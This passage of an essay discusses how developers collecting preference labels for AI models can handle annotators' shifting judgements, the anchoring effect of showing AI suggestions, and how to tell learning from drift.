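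Slovic's account suits matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better or how warm a reply should be. A preference that someone forms while reading a poem is still a preference about the poem, and a developer has little reason to look for one true label. It makes more sense to collect judgements from many people who will use the assistant, in conditions close to ordinary use, and to record a 60–40 split instead of only the majority's choice.

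The critics have the stronger case on questions like the care home one, where an annotator must weigh one value against another. A judgement isn't better just because it is later or more stable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort, but not as a summary of a person's values. If an annotator's March and September labels conflict on a question that involves weighing values, the developer should keep both, and may do better to train the assistant to explain the trade-off than to pick a side.

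Projects can make these decisions easier by recording more than the final label. If the screen will show an AI's suggestion, the annotator should judge the pair first, and the project should save that judgement even if she then changes it. Some annotators should never see suggestions, because Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces showed that seeing them can influence people's first judgements of later items. When an annotator changes a label, the form could ask why. An answer like "I missed that he falls when he is alone" is a reason to use the new label, while "The AI preferred the other one" is not.

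For value-laden pairs, a project could also bring back some annotators after a break, show them their conflicting judgements without saying which came first, and ask which they stand by, with "neither" as an option. People who have never done the work could be asked which of those judgements they agree with, if either. If the annotators favour their later views and the newcomers don't, the developer will have to decide whether the annotators have learned something the newcomers haven't. The annotators' reasons may help, because newcomers can consider them without having done the work.

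Developers should also choose the rule before they see the labels. Otherwise they could call a change "learning" when it moves annotators towards the behaviour the developers wanted, and "drift" when it moves them away.
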